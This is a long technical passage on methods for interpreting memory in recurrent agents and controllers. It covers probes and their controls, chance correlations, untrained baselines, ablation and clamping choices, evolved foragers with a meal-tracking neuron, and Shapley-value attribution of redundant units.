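In *Chronocooked*, Pednekar, Garrido-Pérez and colleagues (2026) found that this kind of timing does not work everywhere. Their agents cook soup in a small grid world. In one task, the oven runs for either a short or a long time, and the agent must deliver the soup to the counter that matches the duration. The observation shows whether the oven is on but not how long it has been running. Agents without recurrence always learned to deliver soup, but only 8.3% of training runs produced one that could choose the right counter. For LSTMs with 125 and 256 units, the figures were 100% and 97.9%.

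Pednekar and colleagues conclude that temporal-difference learning, which trains an agent on its successive predictions of reward, is not enough for this task without memory. The small grid may be a simpler explanation for this result. It has at most 15 cells, some occupied by counters, and the longest interval they tested was 32 steps. An agent without memory that returns to a cell while the oven is on sees the same thing and has the same action probabilities as before, so it can't follow a long fixed path. In Deverett's task, by contrast, the agent could move its gaze across a whole screen.

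*Chronocooked* also checks for movement clocks by counting the different action sequences an agent produces while it waits. A count near one suggests that the agent is timing the interval with a fixed routine. The larger recurrent networks produced many different sequences, which suggests an internal clock but doesn't prove one. The corresponding control for a probe is to predict elapsed time from the agent's position and recent actions, and compare that score with the score from the hidden state.

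### Slow signals match by chance

Two signals that change slowly can follow each other closely for a while without any connection between them. Over N independent steps, the correlation between two unrelated signals has a standard deviation of about 1/√N. But if each signal resembles its own previous value, with correlations a and b between neighbouring steps, the effective number of steps is only about

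N(1 − ab)/(1 + ab)

With 10,000 steps and a = b = 0.99, the effective sample size is about 100. The standard deviation of the correlation is therefore 0.10, instead of 0.01 for independent steps, and the best of a few thousand unrelated units could easily reach a correlation above 0.3.

Holding out whole episodes guards against part of this problem, but not every study does it. Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, studied recurrent agents that forage in large, randomly generated arenas. They trained decoders to predict, from the hidden state, the agent's position a given number of steps earlier or later. They used the first 75% of each episode for training and the last 25% for testing. This is safer than splitting the steps at random, because only steps near the cut have close neighbours on the other side. But both parts come from the same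 arena, with its lakes in the same places, so a decoder might succeed partly by learning the agent's habits there. Testing on whole episodes from new arenas would rule this out.

*Time-shifted labels* test for chance matches more directly. The researcher slides the event labels along the episode by a random amount, wrapping the end around to the beginning, and scores the unit again. Each shift should be longer than the signals usually take to change. Repeating this 1,000 times shows how often the unit scores as well on misaligned labels as on the real ones. Shuffling individual steps is too easy a comparison, because it removes the slow changes that cause chance matches. The comparison of early and late events is still necessary, because shifting doesn't rule out a unit that only tracks elapsed time. If the event always comes late, the shifted labels often put it early, and such a unit will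 score better on the real labels.

### The probe learned the task itself

A probe with many adjustable weights may be doing most of the work. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this for probes that read a word's part of speech from ELMo, an early language model. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can only predict them by recognising the word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang call this a *control task*, and define

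selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes do equally well on the real task, but the large network could have done much of it by memorising words. Even the linear probe can memorise a good deal. Measuring selectivity can also change which layer seems to hold more of the information. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer just because words are easier to recognise there.

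Belinkov points out that it is less clear how to build a control task when the property doesn't belong to single words. For a controller, the task needs a substitute for the word, such as a room or a grid square that recurs in both training and test episodes. Each room gets a random label and keeps it on every visit. If the probe predicts these labels well, it can recognise rooms, so it might also predict collisions by memorising which rooms have many of them. New random labels at every step would be useless as a control, because even a probe that memorises well couldn't predict them on test data.

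The 2022 paper *Probing via Prompting* disputes what the control score measures. It found that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when a random model replaced the trained language model. The control score must therefore depend on the representation as well as the probe, and low selectivity may just mean that the representation identifies words clearly.

Other researchers have proposed measuring how much information about the property is lost when a chosen function transforms the representation. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that this criterion and selectivity make very similar errors. In its experiments, the rank correlations between the two were only 0.09 to 0.16, but switching between accuracy and another error measure within one criterion gave correlations about as low. The ranking of probes evidently depends a lot on how they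 are scored. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead counts the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the representations. This penalises a probe that reaches high accuracy only by memorising a lot, and researchers don't have to tune the probe for selectivity first.

Selectivity remains in use despite these objections, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research for AI safety, presents control tasks as a baseline for probes. Control tasks matter most for probes that read the whole hidden state, because a threshold on one unit has almost no capacity to memorise.

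### The same probe on an untrained network

A recurrent network with random weights may already hold information about the past that a probe can read, as the frozen LSTM in the timing task suggested. Running the same analysis on an untrained network of the same design controls for this.

Wijmans and colleagues trained a separate network to draw a map of free and blocked space from the final hidden state of a blind navigation agent. For comparison, they led an agent with random weights along the trained agent's paths. If the untrained agent had chosen its own paths, it would have had different experiences, and a difference in scores could have reflected what each agent encountered as well as what it stored. They scored each map by its overlap with the true one, meaning the area that the two share divided by the area that either covers. The average overlap was 32.5% for the trained agent and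 12.5% for the untrained one.

Training therefore improved the hidden state's information about the surroundings. The remaining 12.5% could come from traces of the path in a random network, or from what the map-drawing network had learned about typical houses. Giving the map-drawing network a blank memory would help separate the two.

Wijmans and colleagues also passed the final hidden state to a second agent, which had to make the same journey. The second agent's path-efficiency score was 13 points higher with the trained agent's memory than with a blank one, while the untrained agent's memory gave no improvement. This is stronger evidence than the maps because a navigating agent could use the stored information. But this was a different agent, trained specifically to use that memory.

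The evidence that training produces time-tracking units is weaker. Lin and colleagues looked for two types of unit that neuroscientists have described in animals: *time cells*, which are active at particular moments, and *ramping cells*, whose activity rises or falls steadily. In untrained networks, almost all of the 128 recurrent units met the usual criteria for time cells, but none qualified as a ramping cell. Finding time cells in a trained agent is therefore very little evidence of what it learned. Ramping cells are better evidence of learning, and they were more common in agents trained to compare two durations than in agents trained on the memory task.

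### Present, but not yet used

A probe that passes all these controls shows that the hidden state contains information about the event, and that the observation, the action, the clock and the probe's own capacity don't explain the score. It does not show that the controller uses the information. Belinkov describes experiments with language models trained on data in which some property was the same in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict that property from the models' representations.

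Agents don't always retain information they don't use, though. When Lin and colleagues changed their memory task so that the left side was always correct, the agents no longer needed to remember the stimulus, and a decoder's accuracy at reading the stimulus fell to chance during the delay.

By contrast, agents carried information about elapsed time even in tasks that did not require timing, possibly because of how they learned. During training, the agents estimate future reward, and this estimate depends on how soon the reward will come. Lin and colleagues trained some agents with separate networks for estimating reward and for choosing actions. Ramping cells appeared in the reward network but were almost absent from the action network. After training, the agent no longer needs the reward estimate to act, so a clear ramp in the reward network may have no effect on behaviour.

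Even in the duration-comparison task, where timing is essential, decoded time did not explain the agents' mistakes. A decoder trained on correct trials read elapsed time just as accurately on trials the agent got wrong. The agents may still use the clock, because the mistakes could come from forgetting the first duration or comparing the two badly.

Lin and colleagues then zeroed time cells or ramping cells, which harmed performance, but zeroing the same number of randomly chosen units harmed it equally. They also zeroed units only in the activity passed to the later layers, keeping the rest of the recurrent activity as recorded. They had to zero many more units this way before performance fell, which suggests that the time-tracking units mattered mostly through their effect on the rest of the recurrent network.

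## Ablating and clamping a single unit

To test whether a controller uses a unit, researchers replace the unit's value while the controller runs and compare its behaviour with that of the unchanged controller. Lin and colleagues did this by zeroing the time cells in their agents. The result depends heavily on the replacement value and on which behaviour is measured.

### Choosing the replacement value

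At each step t, the controller computes its hidden state in the usual way. The researcher then replaces the activation of one unit, h_i(t), before the controller uses the state to choose an action or compute the next state. These are the most common choices:

| Intervention | Value that replaces h_i(t) |
|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 |
| Mean ablation | m_i = [h_i(1) + … + h_i(N)] / N, over N steps of normal runs |
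| Resample ablation | h_i(s), where s is a random step from another episode |
| Clamping on | the unit's typical value after the event |
| Clamping off | the unit's typical value when the event has not happened |

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that mean and resample ablation delete only the information that varies across the recordings. Zero ablation also deletes the constant part. Suppose a unit's activation h is 4.8 before a grasp and 5.2 afterwards, and a later unit computes 3h − 15. The later unit's sum is then −0.6 before the grasp and 0.6 after it. Mean ablation holds h at its average of 5.0, so the sum is always 0 and the grasp signal is gone. Zero ablation makes the sum −15, which is 25 times its normal magnitude and might make the controller fail even if it never uses the grasp signal.

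*Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* held the recurrent state of its robot-arm agents at its average instead of at zero. An agent may use its recurrent state only as a fixed offset, and zeroing the state would then harm the agent even though it has no use for memory.

Zero ablation is sometimes the better choice. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) compared zero and mean ablation on reward models, which are networks that score a language model's answers. Mean ablation gave more variable results, so the study used zero ablation for its other experiments. Zero is also the usual value of a unit that is inactive on most steps. Researchers can check this by plotting the unit's activations before choosing a method. They can also repeat the experiment with another method, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) did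 with mean ablation after running its main experiments with zero ablation.

Mean ablation causes a different problem for a latch, which is always at 0 or 1 and never at its average. Suppose a robot lifts its arm whenever 4h − 1 is above 0, where h is a latch for "object grasped". If the latch is on for 20% of steps, mean ablation sets h to 0.2, so 4h − 1 is −0.2 and the robot never lifts, as if the latch were clamped off. If the latch is on for 30% of steps, 4h − 1 is 0.2 and the robot always lifts, as if the latch were clamped on.

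*Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) proposes ablating a neuron by setting it to its most common value instead of its average. This avoids values the neuron never takes, but for a latch that is usually off, it is the same as clamping the latch off. The controller then receives a "no grasp" signal at every step rather than no information about grasps, because a two-state latch has no neutral value.

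Resample ablation comes closer to removing the information. In the example with the latch on for 20% of steps, the robot would lift on 20% of steps, at moments unrelated to its grasps. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of language models, calls resample ablation probably the most principled method, because every replacement is a value that the network produces naturally. If researchers draw each replacement from another episode at the same step and with the same action, the unit keeps its information about time and action but loses most of its information about the event.

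Another option, which *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) calls optimal ablation, is to search for the constant that reduces performance the least. If even the best constant makes the controller clearly worse, the controller's performance depends on the unit varying.

Clamping a unit to a value it normally takes can still put the network in an unnatural state. If a researcher clamps a grasp latch on while the gripper is open, the other units still reflect an open gripper, and training may never have produced that combination. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that common interventions often push a network's internal state outside its usual range. This is harmless if the later computation is unaffected by the difference. But the change may also activate a pathway that the network never uses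 in normal operation, and *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) warns that such a pathway can produce exactly the behaviour the researcher predicted. In a real network, nobody has an independent record of which interventions worked for the right reason. A prediction that succeeds with several replacement values, and at moments when the event could plausibly have happened, is therefore stronger evidence than a single success.

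### One step or a whole episode

Researchers usually hold the unit at its new value for a whole episode, but changing it for one step can show whether the unit itself stores the record. In the six-step latch example, setting the unit to 0 at step 3 changes the sum at step 4 from 1 to −1, so the unit stays off until the next event. A unit that only copies a latch elsewhere in the network would switch back on at step 4.

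In an LSTM, each unit has a stored cell value and a hidden value, which the rest of the network reads. Zeroing only the hidden value for one step leaves the stored value in place, so the signal may return on the next step. The robot-arm researchers held both values at their averages.

Their results show how much an agent can depend on its recurrent state as a whole. They trained simulated Fetch and Jaco robot arms to reach a red target using a camera image and, for some agents, joint readings. Some agents trained with normal colours and textures, and others with colours and textures that changed at random on every step. In the tests, each arm had 20 steps to reach the target.

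| Agent | Normal success | With recurrent state at its average |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch, normal visuals, no joint readings | 100% | 98.8% |
| Fetch, normal visuals, joint readings | 100% | 99.0% |
| Fetch, random visuals, no joint readings | 98.3% | 65.8% |
| Fetch, random visuals, joint readings | 99.7% | 83.8% |
| Jaco, normal visuals, no joint readings | 99.5% | 91.9% |
| Jaco, normal visuals, joint readings | 99.5% | 94.3% |
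| Jaco, random visuals, no joint readings | 65.0% | 42.2% |
| Jaco, random visuals, joint readings | 99.1% | 74.6% |

The agents trained with random visuals lost between 16 and 33 percentage points, and the others lost at most 8. Perhaps a single image was less reliable when the colours kept changing, so combining several images helped. The experiment can't show what the agents stored, because it removed everything that the recurrent state carries from step to step.

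### Effects build up in a closed loop

The size of an ablation's effect on one step is a poor guide to its effect on a whole episode. In a closed loop, a changed action changes the next observation, and the controller responds to it with a changed hidden state. Suppose an ablation has a 2% chance of causing a fatal mistake on each step and otherwise leaves the action unchanged. The controller will then fail in 87% of 100-step episodes. Feedback can also hide an effect. If an ablation makes an arm drift to the left, the camera will show the target further to the right, and the arm may correct itself.

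*Let It Be Simple* (2026) compared two versions of a vision-language-action policy, one with readings of the arm's own state and one without. The version without the readings matched recorded demonstrations about as accurately as the full version, with errors between 0.93 and 1.03 times as large, but it often failed when it had to control the arm. The researchers then restarted the simulator from exact snapshots of the failed attempts. The full policy rescued 94.4% of the attempts from just before the grasp and 91.7% from the moment of the grasp, while the policy without the readings rescued only 5.6%. Most of the situations were therefore still recoverable, and the failures came from what the policy without the readings did next.

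That experiment removed an input rather than a hidden unit, but its method also works for a progress marker. A researcher can save the simulator state and the hidden state right after an event, then continue once with the unit intact and once with it ablated. Both runs share a past, so any difference between them must come from the ablation or simulator randomness.

*Humanoid Locomotion with a Fly-Inspired Recurrent Controller* (Guan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combined one-step tests with closed-loop runs. The controller has a recurrent state of 3,609 numbers and updates a simulated humanoid robot's joint targets 50 times per second. It was tested on seven terrains at three speeds, and a run counted as complete if the robot survived for 12 seconds and moved far enough forward. The intact controller completed 19 of 21 runs. When the researchers set the recurrent state to zero before every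 update, it completed none, and every run ended after 1.14 to 1.30 seconds, or about 60 updates.

For the one-step tests, Guan and colleagues took 252 recorded moments and calculated what the controller would have done with a zeroed state, without letting it act. Excluding the first moment of each run, when the state is already zero, the most affected joint target typically moved by about 0.6 radians (35 degrees). An error this large can topple a robot quickly, so the falls don't depend on a slow build-up of tiny errors.

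It is less clear that the robot fell because it lost its memory. Each unit's new activation is a mixture of its old one and its current drive d, the total input from the sensors and the other units after negative sums have been set to zero:

h_i(t + 1) = (1 − α)h_i(t) + αd

The mixing weight α ranges from 0.15 to 0.71 across units. Under a constant drive, a unit's activation settles at d. If the state is reset before every update, the activation never exceeds αd, or 15% to 71% of the settled value. The reset also removes the other units' contribution to d. Because the joint commands are weighted sums of these activations, the reset distorts them even when the past contains no useful information. Holding the state at its average would be a better test of memory. Guan and colleagues conclude only that this controller depends on its recurrent state as a whole. Their preprint has not been peer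 reviewed.

The same study shows that an ablation can have no effect simply because the ablated part was already inactive. The controller has a separate branch for depth images, and changing the depth input or zeroing that branch's state left the action unchanged at each of the 252 moments tested. But the robot had received the same artificial depth image throughout, and the branch's output was zero in every intact run. The branch might still matter with real depth images. Before concluding that a controller does not use a unit, researchers should check that the unit was active in the episodes they tested.

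Clamping can affect a controller's behavior too much as well as too little. In *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), strong fixed changes to a robot policy's neurons reduced task success to as little as 1.8%. When a feedback controller continually adjusted the strength of the change, success stayed at about 71%, close to the unsteered level. Task failure under a strong, permanent clamp may therefore be weak evidence about the signal the unit normally carries.

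### Measuring the right behaviour

The total score of an episode often can't show what an ablation did. In the Atari game Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road, an agent can score about 21 points by always moving up. *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent with four active neurons in one layer that scored 22.0 before they were removed and 21.9 after. Another agent had five active neurons in that layer, and removing them reduced its score from 20.8 to 0. Recordings of activity would not have distinguished the two agents. The total score did, but a score of 21.9 shows only that the first agent could still move up. If the agent had lost a reaction to passing cars that contributed very little to the score, the total would not reveal it.

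A better measure is the behaviour that the marker should govern, at the time when the marker should matter. Suppose that a grasp latch is meant to make a robot carry the object to a bin. The researcher would count how often the robot heads for the bin within 20 steps of a grasp. The results might look like this:

| Unit held at its "off" value | Reaches the object | Heads for the bin after a grasp |
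|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 95% |
| Grasp latch | 96% | 30% |
| Typical other unit | 95% | 93% |
| Unit involved in all movement | 40% | 35% |

The latch is off before the grasp, so holding it off should change nothing up to that point. The low figure in the last column is evidence that the latch marks the grasp only because the robot still reaches the object. Holding the bottom-row unit off also keeps the robot from reaching the bin, but it disrupts everything else too.

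The other units in the comparison should be about as active as the candidate, because a candidate can easily look important next to units that rarely fire. In small networks, researchers can ablate every unit in turn. *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (2026) did this with a network that has to stop at the right place along a track. It zeroed each neuron's signals to the other recurrent neurons, left the neuron's connections to the output intact, and measured how far the most likely stopping place moved. Every test used the same prepared inputs at a constant speed, so differences in the network's own movements could not affect the score. This isolates a neuron's effect on the decision to stop, while a closed-loop run would show whether the network can recover from the change.

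The robot-arm researchers also ablated their agents, zeroing one channel at a time in the two image-processing layers rather than in the recurrent layer. A channel is the output of one learned filter across the whole image. They tested the best agent from each training condition on 80 targets for Fetch and 125 for Jaco. Removing any single channel hardly affected the Fetch agents. The effects varied more in the Jaco agents, where a few channels in the first layer were very important.

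One of the Jaco channels looked almost dead when the researchers searched for images that would activate it, yet zeroing it reduced success from 81% to 72%. In conditions that an agent had not trained for, removing a channel sometimes improved the agent's performance. Because ablations commonly change success and can raise or lower it, researchers need to compare an ablation's effect with the effects of many others to judge whether it is unusual.

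### The foragers and their world

Aharonov-Barki and colleagues' study of evolved foragers is still one of the most complete tests of a single unit. Each forager lives for 150 steps on a 30-by-30 grid, from a random starting place. The grid holds 250 poison items, scattered everywhere, and 30 food items in a 10-by-10 zone in the south-west corner. A forager's fitness is the number of food items it eats minus the number of poison items it eats, all divided by 30, so eating all the food and no poison would score 1. The forager can move forward and turn, but it has to stand still to eat.

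Each forager has four sensors that cover the cell beneath it and the three cells ahead. These detect items but don't distinguish food from poison. A smell sensor makes that distinction, but only for an item directly beneath the forager, and it gives random readings on empty cells. Some foragers also have a sensor for their coordinates.

The networks had 15 to 50 neurons. Five or seven held the sensor readings, four output neurons controlled movement and eating, and the rest were *interneurons*, which connect to each other and to the output neurons. All but the sensor neurons were either on or off. In each generation, 100 foragers lived one life each, and the fitter ones were more likely to pass on their connection weights, with some mixing and random changes. After 10,000 to 30,000 generations, the researchers measured the fitness of the final foragers over 5,000 lives each.

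Foragers without the position sensor did far better than the best memoryless programs the researchers could design or train for the same task, which suggested the foragers were using some kind of memory. The researchers then mapped each neuron's average activity across the grid. In every successful forager, at least one neuron was quiet in the food zone and active elsewhere, much like a *place cell*, a neuron in an animal's brain that responds to location.

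The test with the moved food showed that this neuron followed location only in foragers with a position sensor, and followed meals in the others. The researchers also took foragers that had evolved on a grid with one food zone and tested them on a grid with two. The foragers without a position sensor grazed in one zone until food became scarce there, then moved to the other. Those with the sensor grazed only in the south-west corner.

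### Clamping the neuron on and off

The researchers clamped the neurons one by one and compared five measures of behaviour. These are the results for the switching neuron in one forager without a position sensor, averaged over 2,000 lives:

| Measure | Normal | Clamped on | Clamped off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps to reach the food zone for the first time | 55.7 | 53.5 | 113.8 |
| Steps to return after leaving it | 24.2 | 93.7 | 15.2 |
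| How often it turns to an item at its side | 22.5% | 17.1% | 30.1% |
| Steps that include a turn | 17.3% | 16.1% | 20.7% |
| Density of search | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.53 |

(The density of search is the number of cells visited, divided by the area of the smallest rectangle around them.)

With the neuron clamped on, the forager found the food zone as fast as usual but took almost four times as long to return to it. With the neuron clamped off, it took twice as long to find the zone but returned sooner than usual and searched more densely. General damage would be unlikely to harm a different half of the task in each case while sparing or improving the other. The foragers still distinguished food from poison whatever the researchers did to the interneurons, because that ability depends on direct connections from sensors to outputs.

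The change in turning was fairly modest in this forager. In a forager with a position sensor, the rate of turning towards items was 4.9% with the unit clamped on and 37.7% with it clamped off, so "exploring in straight lines" describes that forager better.

The neuron does this by adding a fixed amount to the input of each output neuron whenever it fires. Suppose an item on the left adds 2 to the input of the "turn left" neuron, which otherwise receives −1. The total is 1, and the forager turns. If the switching neuron fires and adds −2, the total is −1, and the forager goes straight on. The same sensor reading therefore leads to different actions in the two modes.

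In one forager without a position sensor, the researchers held each interneuron in turn at its average activity. This reduced fitness significantly only for the switching neuron. An on-off neuron never takes its average value, so part of the loss could come from an unnatural input. But holding the neuron fully on or off would probably not have done better, because the forager needs to switch between two behaviors. Aharonov-Barki and colleagues found that always moving straight ahead and always inspecting every item both gave a fitness near zero.

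### Replacing the neuron with a random model

Clamping shows what happens when the neuron's activity no longer depends on meals. Aharonov-Barki and colleagues also asked how much of its normal activity they could replace with a simple rule. In their two-parameter model, the neuron fires by default and always falls silent after a meal. On each later step, it starts firing again with probability p if the forager senses a wall and q if it doesn't. They ran this model in place of the neuron in an evolved forager and let the rest of the network update as usual.

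With the best parameters, p = 0.8 and q = 0.1, the forager reached a fitness of 0.39, compared with 0.42 for the best evolved forager. A rule based only on meals and walls can therefore reproduce most of the neuron's contribution to fitness. The remaining gap is too large to be measurement noise, because the standard deviation of these averages was below 0.003. The researchers suggest that the real neuron's chance of firing again also varies in other useful ways.

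This is stronger evidence than an ablation because it tests an account of what the unit does. If the account had left out something essential, fitness should have fallen much further. Another useful test would start silences of the same length at random moments. If fitness collapsed in that test, the neuron's usefulness would have to come from its link to meals, not just from the regular alternation between grazing and exploring.

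### Judging the neuron by the four claims

The neuron clearly carries information about meals, since its average activity drops sharply after a meal and then recovers. Its activity on a single step gives only limited information. Silence usually means a recent meal, but the neuron is also silent for the first few steps of every life because the network starts in an inactive state. Firing doesn't show whether the last meal was five steps ago or fifty.

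There is good evidence that the marker is *localised* in the forager the researchers examined most closely, where no other interneuron mattered much on its own. The neuron stores the record through its connection to itself, but the other interneurons help determine how long the silence lasts. In their 1999 manuscript, Aharonov-Barki and colleagues say that the joint activity of all the interneurons drives the memory, and that replacing the others with a single constant neuron would not work in practice. In the version published in 2001, they say that the other interneurons merely set the bias of other neurons. The fitness figures in both versions come from clamping one neuron at a time, which can't rule out that several of the others matter together.

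The case that the forager *uses* the marker is the strongest of the four. Clamping the neuron produced each kind of behaviour wherever the forager stood, and the random model restored most of the forager's fitness. But the clamps lasted for whole lives. Changing the neuron for only a few steps after a meal would have tested more directly whether it records that meal.

Moving the food ruled out "place" as a name for the neuron. "Has eaten recently" fits well, but "time since the last meal" fits less well because walls also affect when the neuron starts firing again. In the best evolved forager, it started again with a probability of 0.51 per step near a wall and 0.08 elsewhere, so one step near a wall was about as likely to end the silence as eight or nine steps in the open. Poison also affects the timing. Raising the amount of poison above the level the foragers had evolved with changed only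 the length of the memory, but removing all the poison distorted the timing and reduced performance by 10%, even though nothing harmful was left to eat.

The result doesn't extend to every forager either. When the food zone was in the middle of the grid, foragers evolved that searched for it by walking in diagonals. They also seemed to switch between modes of behaviour, but the researchers found no single neuron responsible for the switch. The researchers report this in the 1999 manuscript but not in the published version.

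## Redundant units and misleading ablations

In some foragers, the researchers found no single switching neuron. These foragers may have had no switch at all, or several neurons may have controlled the switching together, so that removing any one of them made little difference. An ablation that changes nothing is therefore weak evidence that a unit has no role.

An ablation that has a large effect on behavior can also mislead. Suppose a robot carries an object to a bin whenever 2b + 3g − 4 is above 0, where g is a latch for "object grasped" and b is a unit that is always 1. After a grasp, the sum is 1 and the robot heads for the bin. Setting b to 0 lowers that sum to −1, so the robot still picks objects up but never carries them to the bin. Ablating g has the same effect, yet b carries no information about grasps and only supplies a constant without which the sum can't exceed 0. A probe on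 b would do no better than chance, and mean ablation would leave b at 1 and change nothing.

### Two latches for one grasp

Now suppose the robot has two latches, A and B, that both record the grasp. It succeeds in 90% of episodes if at least one latch is intact and in 30% if both are ablated. Ablating either latch alone therefore does not change the success rate, but ablating both lowers it by 60 percentage points.

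The group that studied the foragers dealt with this problem by borrowing a formula from game theory, which Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing a joint payoff fairly among players. Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004), in *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*, treat the units as the players and the network's performance as the payoff. Let v(S) be the performance when only the units in the set S are intact. Start with all n units ablated and restore them one at a time in some order R. A unit's contribution in that order is the change in performance when it comes back, and its *Shapley value* is the average contribution over all n! orders:

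φ_i = (1/n!) Σ_R [v(P_i(R) ∪ {i}) − v(P_i(R))]

Here P_i(R) is the set of units that come before unit i in the order R. Restoring either latch first raises success from 0.3 to 0.9, and restoring the other then adds nothing. Averaged over the two possible orders, each latch adds 0.3, and these values sum to the 0.6 gained by restoring both.

The Shapley value corrects the two zeros, but it doesn't show that the latches are duplicates. Two units that each add 0.3 independently have the same Shapley values, and so do two units that are useless without each other. A measure of *interaction* distinguishes these cases. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, take the pair's joint value and subtract the value each unit has when the other is missing. For the duplicate latches, the result is 0.6 − 0.6 − 0.6 = −0.6.

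| Relation between A and B | Loss without A | Loss without B | Loss without both | Shapley value of each | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicates | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.6 |
| Independent | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Useless alone | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | +0.6 |

### The cost of testing combinations

The number of combinations doubles with every extra unit. Ten units can be intact or ablated in 1,024 ways, 20 units in about a million, and the 128 units of a small LSTM in more than 10^38. Testing each combination also takes many episodes.

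Researchers can sample the orders at random instead of using all of them. In one sampled order, latch A contributes either 0.6 or 0, so an average over 1,000 orders has a standard error of about 0.01. Researchers can also measure some combinations and predict the rest. Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005) did this in *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, using published data on a worm's response to chemicals. They had results for 31 of the 256 possible combinations of eight neuron pairs, and their predictions explained 65% to 80% of the variation in results left out of the fit. Errors in individual predictions partly cancel in a Shapley value, unless they are all in the same direction.

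An earlier method from the forager group also relied on prediction. In *Who Does What?*, Aharonov-Barki, Meilijson and Ruppin give each neuron a contribution c_i, add up the contributions of the intact neurons, and use a nondecreasing function f to convert the sum into a predicted performance. For the two latches, each c is 0.5, and f is 0.3 at a sum of 0 and 0.9 at sums of 0.5 and 1, so losing one latch doesn't lower the predicted performance.

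The first test of the method used a ten-neuron network designed to be hard to analyze. Lesioning one neuron at a time missed the importance of three neurons that could stand in for one another. Correlating activity with performance attributed much of the performance to a neuron that had no effect on it. The new method, fitted to 64 of the 1,024 possible lesion combinations, identified all of these neurons correctly, and its predictions for 230 test combinations had a correlation of 0.998 with the true results.

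Aharonov-Barki and colleagues then applied it to three evolved foragers. The switching neuron had a high contribution in all three. In the forager with a position sensor, the motor neurons' signals to the rest of the network contributed almost nothing. In the other two, these feedback signals contributed a great deal because the memory depended on them. So in at least those two, the switching neuron did not maintain the memory by itself, which clamping one neuron at a time had not settled.

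Keinan and colleagues tested the Shapley method on a model of how lampreys swim and on experiments that temporarily cooled parts of cats' brains. *Axiomatic scalable neurocontroller analysis via the Shapley value* (2006) extended the method to foraging controllers with up to 100 elements.

### Agents that count

Saggie-Wexler and colleagues used Shapley values to find out how a network stores a count. Their agents forage in the same kind of world as the earlier agents, but have to stand still on a food item for exactly K steps to eat it. The sensor readings stay the same throughout the wait, so the network has to keep the count itself. For each K from 1 to 6, the researchers evolved ten-neuron networks in 30 runs with simple on-off neurons and 30 runs with neurons that can also accumulate input over several steps.

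They then lesioned the neurons of the successful agents in every combination. A lesioned neuron was not silent but fired at random, at its usual average rate. This keeps any constant contribution, like that of unit b, and destroys the timing. To summarise the Shapley values c of the N neurons, the researchers used a distribution index:

D = 1 − σ(c) / √((N − 1)/N²)

where σ(c) is the standard deviation of the values, scaled to add up to 1. D is 0 if one neuron does everything and 1 if all contribute equally. If two of ten neurons share the work evenly, it is 0.33.

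The average D rose with K in both kinds of network. Since the tasks differed only in the length of the wait, the extra neurons were probably helping to count. The evidence is weaker for long waits because few runs produced a successful agent. At K = 6, the averages come from four agents with on-off neurons and six with accumulating ones.

The on-off networks need more neurons because counting to K takes K different states, since with constant input a network that returns to an earlier state will repeat itself. In an agent that counted to 5, a different group of neurons fired on each step. In a series of agents evolved to count ever further, two neurons were enough to count to 3, while counting to 6 or 7 took five. These neurons work together and are not redundant, so losing one would probably disrupt the sequence.

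A single accumulating neuron can time several steps. On each step it keeps a fraction E of its previous voltage, adds its current input, and fires if the total exceeds 0.05. In one agent, which waited for 7 steps, the main counting neuron had an E of 0.43. If its voltage started at zero, a constant input of 0.03 would raise it to 0.030, 0.043, 0.048 and 0.051 on successive steps, so it would fire on the fourth. The actual neuron built up voltage from step 3 of the wait and fired on step 6.

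The researchers lesioned this agent's 100 connections only while it stood on food, and scored how often it ate the food it reached, to separate counting from its other behavior. Only four of the ten neurons took part in counting. A lesion lasting the agent's whole life, scored by total food eaten, would not have distinguished these neurons from those needed to find food.

### A second lesion that undoes the first

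Fakhar and Hilgetag studied a small network that evolved to play the arcade game Space Invaders. The network averaged 337 points, against 148 for random play. They cut each connection in turn, and cutting the one from neuron 0 to itself did the most damage. Removing neuron 0 and all 11 of its connections did almost no harm.

Neuron 0 stands for the action "do nothing". One of the network's inputs excites it, and its connection to itself inhibits it, whereas a latch's self-connection keeps the unit on. Cutting the self-connection makes the neuron so active that the agent keeps choosing to do nothing. Cutting the exciting input as well keeps the neuron quiet, and the agent plays normally again. The self-connection prevents one action from crowding out the others, so the damage from cutting it doesn't show that it stores a record of anything in the game.

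Neuron 0 also had the highest Shapley value, although the network played just as well when only that neuron was removed. Fakhar and Hilgetag trace this value to the self-connection. This explains why the connection matters, but it doesn't fully explain the neuron's high value, because removing the whole neuron always removes the exciting input too.

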